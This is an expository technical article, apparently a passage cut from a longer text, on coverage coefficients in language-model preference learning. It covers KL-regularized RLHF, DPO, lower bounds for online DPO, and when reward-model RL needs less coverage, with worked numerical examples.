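# Coverage coefficients and the limits of preference learning from a language model's own samples

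## What is a coverage coefficient, and how does a model learn from comparisons of its own samples?

Preference learning is a stage in training a language model. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, a person or another AI model picks the better one, and an update makes responses like the chosen one more probable. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces to work on preference-based reinforcement learning from 2011. The responses usually come from the model itself, so the comparisons include only what it happens to write.

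A coverage coefficient is the probability of a response under some better policy, divided by its probability under the distribution that supplied the data. A coefficient near 1 means the data already look like the better policy's output. A coefficient of 10,000 means some response is 10,000 times rarer in the data than in that output. Most theorems about how many comparisons a learner needs include this ratio, and when it is large, some methods can fail to learn at all.

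### Preferences, rewards and the base policy

Here x is a prompt and y is a complete response. A policy π is a language model treated as a rule that assigns each possible response a probability, π(y|x). Models produce text token by token, but most of the theory treats the whole response as a single choice. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call this a reasonable simplification in *The Importance of Online Data*, because nothing happens between tokens except that the text grows. Training starts from a base policy π_ref, typically a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers.

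The usual account of how people choose is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The choices depend only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of the choices, so comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of reward. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

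Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, an ordinary one with reward 0 and an excellent one with reward 1. The base policy gives the ordinary response with probability 0.9999 and the excellent one with probability 0.0001. A labeller who sees both prefers the excellent one with probability σ(1) = 0.731, so even a comparison that includes it provides noisy evidence.

Training does not simply chase reward. The standard target is the KL-regularized objective,

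J_β(π) = (expected reward of π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away. The number β sets the price of moving; some papers write γ for it or work with η = 1/β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is reliable only near the responses it came from, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

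The objective has an exact solution, the regularized optimum:

π*_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. The constant Z(x) makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

With β = 0.1, the excellent response has weight 0.0001 × e^10 ≈ 2.203 and the ordinary one has weight 0.9999. Dividing by their sum gives the excellent response a probability of 0.688. Raising that probability to 1 would add more penalty than reward. A policy that always gave the excellent response would have a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 × ln(10,000) ≈ 0.921, for a net value of 0.079. The regularized optimum has an expected reward of 0.688 and a penalty of 0.571, for a net value of 0.116. The base policy has no penalty and a net value of 0.0001.

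### Two ways to train

Nobody observes r directly, so training uses labelled pairs (x, y⁺, y⁻), where y⁺ is the preferred response. The older method has two stages. A trainer first fits a reward model r̂ by minimizing the average of −log σ(r̂(x,y⁺) − r̂(x,y⁻)), the standard loss for predicting which of two options is preferred. Then a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximize r̂ minus the KL penalty. The algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them with r̂ and shifts probability toward the ones that score well.

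Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for π*_β and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is practically impossible to compute for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the Z(x) terms cancel. Any policy π therefore defines an implicit reward, r̂_π(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and a trainer can fit that to the labels directly. The DPO loss is the average over the labelled pairs of

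−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ).

We can check this with the two-response case. At the regularized optimum, the excellent response's implicit reward is 0.1 × ln(0.688/0.0001) ≈ 0.884, and the ordinary response's is 0.1 × ln(0.312/0.9999) ≈ −0.116. The difference is exactly 1, which is the true reward gap.

A gradient step on this loss raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a weight of σ(r̂_π(x,y⁻) − r̂_π(x,y⁺)). At the start of training, when π equals π_ref, every pair has a weight of one half. The weight is near zero for pairs that the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin and near one for pairs that it badly misranks. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left out the weighting.

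Both routes lead to π*_β if the fit is perfect everywhere. Song and colleagues show that the two routes need different kinds of coverage when the fit is good only where there are data.

### Where the samples and the labels come from

The words "online" and "offline" are a real nuisance in this literature, because authors apply them to three different arrangements.

The simplest setup uses only fixed labels. Someone samples pairs from π_ref, has them labelled, and minimizes a loss on the labelled pairs. The original form of DPO works this way. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalizes this setup, in which the fitted model has no influence on its training data.

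The two-stage route uses fixed labels plus fresh unlabelled samples. PPO keeps drawing new responses from the changing policy, and the reward model scores them. These scores add no information about human preferences beyond what was in the old comparisons, because the reward model was fitted to those comparisons. The new samples do show which responses the policy now gives and how far it has drifted from π_ref. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires samples from that policy but no labels. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the split as a form of semi-supervised learning, with labelled data for the reward and unlabelled data for the behaviour.

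Collecting new labels on new samples can add knowledge of the preferences themselves. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol in which, each round, the current policy writes two responses, an annotator compares them, the pair is added to the data set, and a new fit produces the next policy. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration if the responses come directly from the current policy and no mechanism favours new or informative ones. Deliberate exploration adds such a mechanism. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* analyses a greedy scheme in which every update is regularized to the original base policy, however many rounds have passed. Even with new labels, online preference optimization "remains constrained by what the learner actually produces," as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026)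 notes.

The confusion over naming is mostly about the two-stage route. Song and colleagues call it online because the policy keeps sampling. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, classify the same procedure as offline alignment because the labels never change. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "so-called *online*" for any training on the model's own samples. *Humanline* (2025) uses "online" as shorthand for online and on-policy together, and the feedback may come from a learned reward model, which makes fresh labels harder to distinguish from recycled ones. *BPO* (2024) distinguishes the terms most clearly. It calls a method online if it trains on samples from intermediate models, and on-policy only if all its samples come from the policy being trained. Some methods are still borderline. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage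 Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that methods that collect data in batches are, strictly speaking, only partially online.

So a theorem that "online beats offline" may be about the value of extra samples or the value of extra labels, which differ in price. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count separately the responses that the model must generate and the responses that someone must judge. For coverage, it is useful to separate offline from online learning by how the labels are collected. Offline learning then means learning from comparisons collected once, even if the policy keeps sampling. On-policy preference learning means repeatedly sampling from the updated model, having those samples compared, and training again.

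### The worst case and the average

Let μ be the distribution that supplied the responses for labelling. The worst-case coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C_max(π) = the largest value, over prompts and responses, of π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

The average coverage coefficient takes the same ratio and averages it over responses drawn from π:

C_avg(π) = E_{x, y∼π} [ π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ].

In the two-response case, with data from the base policy, the ratio is 0.688/0.0001, or about 6,880, for the excellent response and 0.312 for the ordinary one. The worst-case coefficient of π*_β is therefore about 6,880, and the average one is 0.688 × 6,880 + 0.312 × 0.312, or about 4,730. Foster and colleagues informally interpret the worst-case coefficient as the number of responses one must draw from the base policy to get a high reward by chance. This interpretation is reasonably accurate here, since the excellent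 response appears once in 10,000 draws on average.

The ratio of probabilities matters for learning because its maximum, the worst-case coefficient, is the largest factor by which a reward model's mean squared error can grow when the average moves from the data to the policy. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about the ordinary response and wrong by 1 about the excellent one. Its mean squared error on data from the base policy is 0.0001, so it would look very accurate in any test on held-out data. Under π*_β its mean squared error is 0.688, which is 6,880 times as large, and 6,880 is the worst-case coefficient.

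The average coefficient, C_avg(π), is the mean square under μ of the weights used in importance sampling. This method estimates a policy's expected reward from responses drawn from μ by weighting each scored response by π/μ. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use this estimator to introduce coverage, since it works only if the ratio is finite and the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the bound on the ratio. Estimating the expected reward of π*_β this way to a standard error of 0.1 would take about 473,000 directly scored responses from the base policy. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the average coefficient, which equals one plus the χ² divergence, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

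An average can never exceed a maximum, so a bound on the worst-case coefficient also bounds the average one. The reverse is not true, because the worst-case coefficient can be much larger than the average. For example, if the base probability of the excellent response drops to one in a million and everything else stays the same, the regularized optimum gives that response a probability of only about 0.022. The worst-case coefficient is then about 21,550, and the average one is about 465.

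Long responses can easily have large ratios, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, and so is the ratio. If a policy favours each token of a 100-token answer by a factor of 1.1, the ratio for the whole answer is about 13,800. Jiang and Xie describe the same effect in general sequential problems, where the bound on the ratio is a per-step bound raised to the power of the number of steps.

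Much of the theory assumes μ = π_ref, but the two can differ. Public preference data often come from other models, and Rafailov and colleagues suggest that when the model that generated the data is unavailable, the trainer should approximate it by fitting a base policy to the preferred responses. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) uses one policy for collecting the data and a separate one for anchoring the penalty. Of the two, the policy that collected the data is the one that matters for coverage.

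The idea of coverage comes from reinforcement learning theory, where it was called concentrability. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) proved error bounds for an approximate planning method. These bounds scale with the concentrability of future states, which is roughly how strongly a controller's later states can concentrate where the learner has few samples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces coverage in offline reinforcement learning back to that work. In reinforcement learning, the ratio compares how often two policies visit each pair of state and action. When the state is a single prompt and the action is a single response, it reduces to the ratio above.

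### Which policies must the data cover?

Each policy has its own coverage coefficient, so a theorem has to specify which policies' coefficients it bounds. The strictest condition is all-policy coverage, also called global coverage, which requires C_max(π) to stay below some number for every policy the learner might output. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines the coefficient as the largest ratio over all policies in the class, all prompts and all responses. If the class contains every policy, it includes the one that always gives the rarest response, and the coefficient is one over that response's probability. In the two-response case, that is 10,000. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most one, so some text has a probability of about 10^−470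 or less, and the coefficient is at least about 10^470. All-policy coverage is therefore a usable assumption only when something restricts the class.

Local coverage supplies such a restriction. Song and colleagues require a bounded ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref. In the two-response case, a radius of 1 allows policies that give the excellent response up to about 15.5 per cent of the time, so the coefficient is about 1,555. They warn that the local coefficient is finite for any finite radius but can be exponentially large, because a policy can have a small KL divergence from π_ref and still have a huge ratio on a response it rarely gives.

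Single-policy coverage, or single-policy concentrability, bounds the coefficient of one policy, usually an optimal one. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) contrasts it with the uniform conditions of earlier work and notes that the single-policy coefficient is typically much smaller. If the chosen policy is the regularized optimum π*_β, the coefficient changes with β, which *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* marks with a subscript. At β = 1, π*_β gives the excellent response a probability of only 0.00027 and the worst-case coefficient is 2.7, so coverage is very good but the policy is hardly better than the base.

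All of these conditions treat responses as unrelated items, so a response missing from the data is a complete unknown. A model that generalizes can infer something about a missing response from those in the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that a density ratio ignores the structure of the reward functions under consideration, so it is an imprecise measure of how good a data set is. Feature coverage accounts for this structure when the reward is a linear function of a feature vector φ(x,y). Kim and colleagues take the covariance matrix V(π) of the features under each policy, centred for each prompt, and define the coefficient as the smallest C for which C·V(μ) − V(π) is positive semidefinite. This means that along any direction in feature space, the variance of π's responses is at most C times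 that of the data.

Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The feature vector changes by the same amount from the first response to the second as from the second to the third. Comparing the first two is therefore enough to determine how the third compares, even if it never appears in the samples. The density ratio for the third response is then infinite, but the feature coefficient is finite. With only two responses, there is little information to share between comparisons. A single feature, equal to 1 for the excellent response and 0 for the ordinary one, has variance 0.2147 under π*_β and 0.0001 under π_ref, which gives a coefficient of about 2,150.

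| Condition | Policies that the data must cover | Coefficient in the two-response case |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy coverage | Every policy | 10,000 |
| Local coverage, KL radius 1 | Policies close to π_ref; excludes π*_β | about 1,555 |
| Local coverage, KL radius 5.72 | A wider ball that just includes π*_β | about 6,880 |
| Single-policy coverage, worst case | π*_β only | about 6,880 |
| Single-policy coverage, average | π*_β only | about 4,730 |
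| Feature coverage | π*_β only, by directions in feature space | about 2,150 |

All-policy coverage bounds every policy in the class, so it implies local coverage at any radius if the class includes the policies in the ball, and single-policy coverage of an optimum if the class includes that optimum. Local coverage implies single-policy coverage of π*_β only if the ball is wide enough to contain that policy. A bound on the worst-case ratio for a policy implies the same bound on its feature coefficient, which, as Kim and colleagues note, may be far smaller than the largest ratio. None of the converse implications holds. For example, a data set drawn from π*_β covers that policy perfectly but may contain almost nothing about any other.

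### A cap from regularization

The penalty in the objective has a side effect that the theory uses constantly: it limits how badly the base policy can cover the regularized optimum. Huang, Li and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and R_max. (If they lie in some other interval of that length, shift them; the shift changes neither the preferences nor π*_β.) From the formula for the optimum,

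π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The numerator is at most exp(R_max/β). The denominator is an average of exp(r/β) over responses from the base policy, and since no reward is negative, every term in that average is at least 1, and so is Z(x). Hence, with data from the base policy,

C_max(π*_β) ≤ exp(R_max/β).

The KL divergence of π*_β from π_ref is therefore at most R_max/β, so a KL ball of that radius around π_ref always contains the optimum. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) relies on the observation that regularization keeps every candidate for the optimal policy within a bounded likelihood ratio of the base.

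For the two responses, R_max = 1 and β = 0.1 give a cap of e^10, about 22,000. The actual coefficient, 6,880, is the cap divided by Z ≈ 3.2. As the excellent response gets rarer, Z falls toward 1 and the coefficient rises toward the cap, nearly reaching it in the one-in-a-million case.

The cap holds for any base policy, however poor, partly because the regularized optimum π*_β itself depends on the base policy π_ref. When a good response is too rare under π_ref, the penalty for giving it outweighs its reward, so π*_β rarely produces it. The coefficient can therefore be finite even when the optimum is poor.

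The cap is also exponential in 1/β. It is 2.7 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, the excellent response has probability 0.99998 under the regularized optimum, and the true coefficient is just under 10,000, since the coefficient cannot exceed one over the base probability. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small β, where the cap is weakest, because only a small β allows the trained policy to move far enough from the base to produce something new.

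## Why can sampling from the model fail to reveal a better response?

When β is small, the regularized optimum may give high probability to a response that the base policy almost never gives. A model that learns only from its own samples can't learn from that response until it samples it. Xie and colleagues proved how long this can take for online DPO, the form of passive exploration that refits the policy with the DPO loss in every round.

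Their result concerns a single prompt with two possible responses. For every β below about 0.087, they construct a base policy from which online DPO can make no progress for a long time. With constant probability (a chance that doesn't vanish as β shrinks), every policy it produces has a net value at least 1/8 below that of the regularized optimum, for any number of rounds T up to

½ · exp(1/(8β)).

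The rewards in the construction are ½ and 1, so 1/8 is a large loss. The limit on T is trivial at moderate β and grows very fast as β gets smaller.

| β | Base probability of the better response | Limit on T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.082 | about 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.0019 | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000037 | about 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1.4 × 10^−11 | about 36 billion |

### The proof, step by step

The better response has reward 1 and the ordinary one has reward ½. The base policy gives the better response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between only two policies, π_ref and π*_β, and a single correctly labelled comparison of the two responses would lead it to favour the right policy.

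Online DPO starts at π_ref. Its first two samples are both the ordinary response with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. When this happens, the labeller compares a response with itself. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss are then equal for any policy, so their difference is zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2. Both candidate policies have this loss, so π_ref is a valid choice for the next round. If online DPO chooses it, the second round starts where the first did, and the argument repeats.

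The proof breaks the tie in favour of π_ref. A learner that broke it the other way would reach the optimum by luck. But gradient training would stay at π_ref, because when the two responses in a pair are identical, the push up on y⁺ and the push down on y⁻ cancel, leaving a gradient of zero.

The probability that both samples are the ordinary response in all T rounds is at least (1 − 2ε)^T. When T reaches the theorem's limit of 1/(2ε), this lower bound is roughly 1/e, or 37 per cent. At β = 0.05, the exact probability that all 12 samples in six rounds are the ordinary response is 36 per cent.

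We still have to show that the base policy does worse than the regularized optimum. A policy that always gave the better response would gain ½(1 − ε) in expected reward over the base policy, which is at least ¼ because ε is at most ½. Its KL penalty would be β · ln(1/ε), which equals 1/8 by our choice of ε. The net gain is therefore at least ¼ − 1/8 = 1/8, and the regularized optimum does at least as well.

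In the construction, a rarer response takes longer to find, but the penalty for adopting it is also larger, growing with ln(1/ε). Setting ε = exp(−1/(8β)) holds the penalty at 1/8 while the wait grows exponentially in 1/β. The constants are conservative. With ε = exp(−1/(4β)), the same argument gives a loss of almost 1/4 at small β, and the limit at β = 0.01 rises from 134,000 rounds to 36 billion.

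### Why fresh samples don't help

On-policy sampling is useful when updates change what the model writes. Here no comparison has included the better response, so no update has raised its probability, and the next two samples have the same tiny chance of including it. Until a sample includes it, T rounds of sampling, labelling and refitting amount to drawing T pairs from the base policy.

For this reason the proof also covers offline DPO, where Xie and colleagues treat the last policy in the sequence as the output of training. It also covers iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of pairs from each policy before refitting. The limit then applies to the total number of pairs, so larger batches don't avoid it.

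In the earlier example, where the excellent response has a base probability of 0.0001, the chance that n pairs all miss it is 0.9999^(2n). This falls to one half at about 3,470 pairs, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing the response at least once requires about 15,000. Until the excellent response appears, every labelled pair compares the ordinary response with itself. These figures don't measure how fast a learner improves once it has informative pairs.

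Several empirical papers had reported that offline DPO does worse than PPO and attributed this to the lack of on-policy sampling. Xie and colleagues describe a different problem, poor coverage, which they say also makes PPO and the online variants of DPO fail, even though these methods sample on-policy.

Updating the policy can even make the problem worse. They note that when both responses in a pair come from the current policy, learning can stall at small β even if the base policy has good coverage. For example, suppose the base policy gives each response half the time, β is 0.01, and the learner can choose the base policy, the optimum or the optimum's mirror image, which favours the ordinary response. The first pair that contains both responses gets the wrong label with probability 1 − σ(½) ≈ 0.38. If that happens, the learner moves to the mirror image, which gives the better response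 with probability 2 × 10^−22, and it will practically never sample that response again. Drawing one response of each pair from π_ref prevents this, but it doesn't help if π_ref itself almost never gives the better response.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* samples in this mixed way and proves that, without any exploration bonus, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only like log T. This is consistent with the lower bound because the theorem's bound also contains a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.01 that factor is about 10^43, so the bound guarantees nothing for any feasible training run. The paper leaves open whether the factor is necessary. The construction above suggests that some exponential factor is, at least if ties go to the base policy. Before the first informative pair, the current policy is still π_ref, so both sampling schemes draw from the same distribution and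 have a shortfall of at least 1/8 per round.

### The bound in terms of coverage

At small β the optimum in this construction gives the better response almost always, so its coverage coefficient is close to 1/ε, and the limit on T is about half of that. At β = 0.05 the coefficient is 12.2 and the limit is 6. Foster and colleagues restate the result in this form. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed small number of reward features, the number of judged responses that online DPO needs is, in the worst case and up to constants, at least

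min{ C_max(π*_β), exp(R_max/β) }.

The second term is the cap from regularization, so it is never smaller than the first, but it shows how large the first can become. When R_max is smaller than β, the cap is below e ≈ 2.7, and Foster and colleagues note that online DPO then uses data efficiently.

A large coefficient doesn't always mean a large loss. The net value of the regularized optimum equals β · ln Z, an identity that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* uses to measure regret. For a single prompt whose best response has reward R_max, C_max is exp(R_max/β)/Z, so

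net value of π*_β = R_max − β · ln C_max(π*_β).

In the example with β = 0.1, this gives 1 − 0.1 × ln(6,880) ≈ 0.116, as before. The larger the coefficient, the less there is to gain from finding the best response, and at the cap the gain is zero. For the gain to be at least Δ, the coefficient can be at most exp((R_max − Δ)/β). This is still exponential in 1/β, but the exponent is smaller than the restated bound suggests, so the word "constants" has to include a constant inside the exponent.

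### How special is the bad case?

The exponential growth arises because the proof uses a different base policy for each β. With a fixed base policy, lowering β doesn't make any response rarer. A response with base probability 0.0001 has an even chance of appearing within about 3,470 pairs, whether β is 0.1 or 0.001. β controls how rare a response can be and still be worth the penalty. Real base models are also not constructed to make good responses rare, and Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which pre-trained models cover the tasks of interest well.

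The two responses also share no features, so a learner can get information about the better one only from comparisons that include it. In Song and colleagues' three-response example, the learner could infer a response's value from other comparisons.

The problem is hard only because of where the samples come from. Drawing each of the two responses half the time would give every policy a coverage coefficient of at most 2, and a few dozen labels would usually identify the better response. Xie and colleagues stress that online DPO needs exponentially many samples even in such a simple case, whereas a suitable exploration bonus can avoid this.

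But sharing features across prompts does not always remove the difficulty. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a related setting in which a checker marks each complete response right or wrong. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, with k options per token. A single weight vector determines the model's choices on every prompt, so success on one prompt can help with another. If the sampling distribution gives the correct response with probability at least α, a form of policy gradient can raise the model's probability of answering correctly to 1 − δ with about (1/α + 1/δ)/γ² checks, where γ measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones.

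Their lower bound depends on how the base model does on its hardest prompts. To bring the average error below δ, a learner must succeed on nearly all prompts outside the worst fraction δ. Let Q be the base model's probability of giving the correct response at that cut-off. For some base models and features, every learner needs about 1/(Qγ²) checks, however it picks the responses to test. For responses of N tokens with k options each, Q can be as small as k^−N, which is 10^−20 for 20 tokens with 10 options each. Like the result for online DPO, this is a worst case, but it also applies to learners that explore deliberately. Feedback after every token replaces the factor k^N with N·k.

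### Zero probability and small probability

Some papers make the stronger claim that preference training can never take a model beyond what its base model supports. In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) count a model as capable of answering a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. They argue that because the trained policy is a reweighting of the base policy, it cannot gain an answer to which the base policy gives zero probability. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* contains the same algebra, with an upper bound and a positive lower bound on the ratio of trained to base probability, so the two policies give zero probability to exactly the same responses.

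The algebra is correct, since zero times any finite factor is zero, but language models don't give responses a probability of zero. They use the softmax function to turn each token's finite score into a positive probability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives every finite response the generation rules permit a positive probability. Under Lv and colleagues' definition, even an untrained network could therefore answer every question.

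A decoding rule that discards unlikely tokens at each step gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. Training pairs collected this way can exclude a response that π_ref permits, and any policy that can produce that response then has an infinite coverage coefficient.

Even when a better response has nonzero probability, sampling can miss it if too few samples are drawn. If a model answers a question correctly with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Wu and colleagues therefore call a question accessible when s exceeds a chosen positive threshold, and they measure access with a stated number of attempts, up to 8,192 on mathematics problems. With s = 0.0001, all 8,192 attempts would still fail 44 per cent of the time. If they do all fail, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that s is below about 0.00037.

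The difference between zero and a small probability matters most when β is small. Suppose an excellent response has reward 1 and a base probability of 10^−12, the ordinary response has reward 0, and β is 0.01. The regularized optimum gives the excellent response almost every time, for a net value of about 0.72 after the regularization penalty. But a learner that explores passively would need about 350 billion labelled pairs for a 50% chance of seeing that response once.

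## Does reinforcement learning on a learned reward need less coverage than DPO?

When the comparisons leave out a good response, a learner may never find out how good it is. Training may also make a bad response common if the comparisons leave it out, because no label ranks it below another response. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this second way, and that reinforcement learning on a learned reward avoids this failure if the reward model's scores are bounded.

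Both methods in the comparison start from the same fixed set of labelled pairs, sampled from the base policy. Reinforcement learning also draws new unlabelled samples from the policy it is training and uses them to measure how far that policy has moved from π_ref.

### A good fit that leaks probability

The counterexample has three responses and no prompt. The base policy gives positive probability only to the first two responses, so the data contain only those. Song and colleagues assume that DPO has fitted the data well. Specifically, they shift its implicit reward by β log Z to put it on the same scale as the true reward, and assume that the mean squared error over the base policy's responses is then at most ε. This assumption favors DPO because it also fixes the level of the reward, whereas comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

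Now take a policy whose implicit reward is too low by √ε on both of the first two responses. Its mean squared error is exactly ε, so it meets the assumption. Its probabilities are

π(y₁) = π*_β(y₁) · e^(−√ε/β) and π(y₂) = π*_β(y₂) · e^(−√ε/β).

The regularized optimum assigns these two responses a total probability of one. The policy here assigns them only e^(−√ε/β), so the rest must go to the third response. Since π_ref assigns that response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's net value is minus infinity.

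Suppose we add a third response, with reward 0, to the earlier example with β = 0.1. An error of 0.01 on each of the other two responses (a mean squared error of 0.0001) moves 9.5 per cent of the probability to the third.

The leaking policy and the regularized optimum have the same DPO loss on every pair, because scaling down the probabilities of both covered responses by the same factor leaves the difference between their log-ratios unchanged. More labels on the same two responses wouldn't change this. Without the extra assumption about the reward's level, the leak could be any size.

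Song and colleagues prove the same result for identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. Minimizing IPO's expected loss, even exactly, fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two covered responses.

These results concern the worst policy that fits the data, and gradient training might never find it. But the leak does occur in a small simulation by Song and colleagues. They used 500 unrelated responses, took labelled pairs from only half of them, and found that DPO raised the average probability of the other half. (When responses share features, a shift toward unlabelled responses can be useful.)

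### The two upper bounds

If all-policy coverage holds with coefficient C_all, then DPO's shortfall in net value, J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π_DPO), is at most a constant times C_all · √ε. The proof has three steps.

1. The DPO policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective for its own implicit reward r̂, so π*_β cannot beat it on that objective. The KL terms cancel, and the shortfall is at most the average of (r(y) − r̂(y)) − (r(y′) − r̂(y′)), with y drawn from π*_β and y′ from the DPO policy.
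2. This average is at most the root mean square of the same quantity.
3. Each of the two responses is at most C_all times as probable under its policy as under π_ref. Moving from the base policy to these two policies therefore multiplies the mean square by at most C_all², and its root by at most C_all.

The last step uses the coverage of both the trained policy and the optimum. For reinforcement learning, we can bound how far the trained policy moves from the base policy if the reward model's scores all lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy is then the regularized optimum for a reward whose range is at most 2R′, so by the cap from regularization it stays inside a KL ball of radius 2R′/β around the base policy.

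The true optimum π*_β is also in this ball if the true rewards lie in the same range. Only policies in this ball need coverage. If their ratios stay below C_loc and the reward model has mean squared error ε, the shortfall is at most a constant times C_loc · √ε. In the three-response counterexample, every policy in the ball gives the third response zero probability, so that response does not affect C_loc, but C_all is infinite.

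Song and colleagues conjecture that covering π*_β alone would not be enough for reinforcement learning on a learned reward. However, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that covering a single policy can be enough if the learner uses pessimism.

### Does the separation survive realistic probabilities?

Much of the difference comes from treating the reward model's scores as bounded and DPO's implicit reward as unbounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would fail on the same counterexample if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They argue that the different treatment is reasonable in practice because trainers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's scores, while β log(π/π_ref) has no equally natural limit.

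The counterexample also needs a response with a base probability of exactly zero. With finitely many responses, that is the only way for all-policy coverage to fail outright. A softmax never produces a zero, and *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) rules zeros out by assuming that every log-probability is bounded. To see how much of the result still holds without a zero, we can give the third response a tiny base probability and keep the leak at 9.5 per cent.

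| Base probability of the third response | Net value of the leaking policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ |
| 10^−470 | about −10.2 |
| 10^−12 | about −0.13 |

The regularized optimum has a net value of 0.116 and the base policy has almost exactly 0, so even a leak of 10^−12 makes the trained policy worse than the base policy. The third response is so rare that its huge error hardly changes the mean squared error.

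The bound on the reward model still protects reinforcement learning here. At 10^−12, the leaking policy's implicit reward for the third response is about 2.65 above that of the ordinary response. A reward model clipped to scores between 0 and 1 can't produce a gap that large. Even if it wrongly gave the third response the maximum score of 1, exact optimization would give that response a probability of about seven in a billion.

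Song and colleagues give an example in which every response has nonzero probability under the base model. One response has base probability 1/n⁴, and DPO overestimates its reward by n, which adds only 1/n² to the mean squared error. With n = 10, the response has a base probability of one in 10,000, and the overestimate adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. At β = 0.1, DPO's policy would give that response almost every time.

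However, the guarantee for reinforcement learning does not always require less coverage. In the two-response example, the rewards span an interval of length 1, so centering them on zero gives R′ = ½ and the ball has radius 10. A policy that always gives the excellent response has a KL divergence of 9.2, the largest of any policy. The ball therefore contains every policy, and C_loc equals C_all, at 10,000.

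For long texts, C_loc can be too large to be useful. If a response has base probability 10^−470, a policy in the ball can still produce it about 0.9 per cent of the time, which makes C_loc about 10^468. Oddly, a response with base probability zero does not increase C_loc at all.

We can make better use of the bounded reward because the proof only has to cover the trained policy, not every policy in the ball. For any response, however rare, the cap from regularization also limits the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the base policy's to exp(2R′/β), about 22,000 here. If we use this cap in place of C_loc in the third step of the proof, we don't need a separate coverage assumption. However, the resulting bound is exponential in 1/β and requires exact optimization, which PPO only approximates.

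The upper bounds can also greatly overstate the number of labels needed. A reward model's mean squared error on differences in reward is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the bounds imply that the number needed is proportional to the square of the coefficient. With a coefficient of 10,000 and a target shortfall of 0.01, that is about a trillion labels, ignoring constant factors. A rough direct calculation for the two-response example gives about three million. A smaller upper bound for reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prove that it needs fewer labels.

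Unlabelled samples can't eliminate the need for coverage. Kim and colleagues prove a coverage-dependent worst-case lower bound for learning from a fixed set of comparisons.

### How the shape of the loss matters

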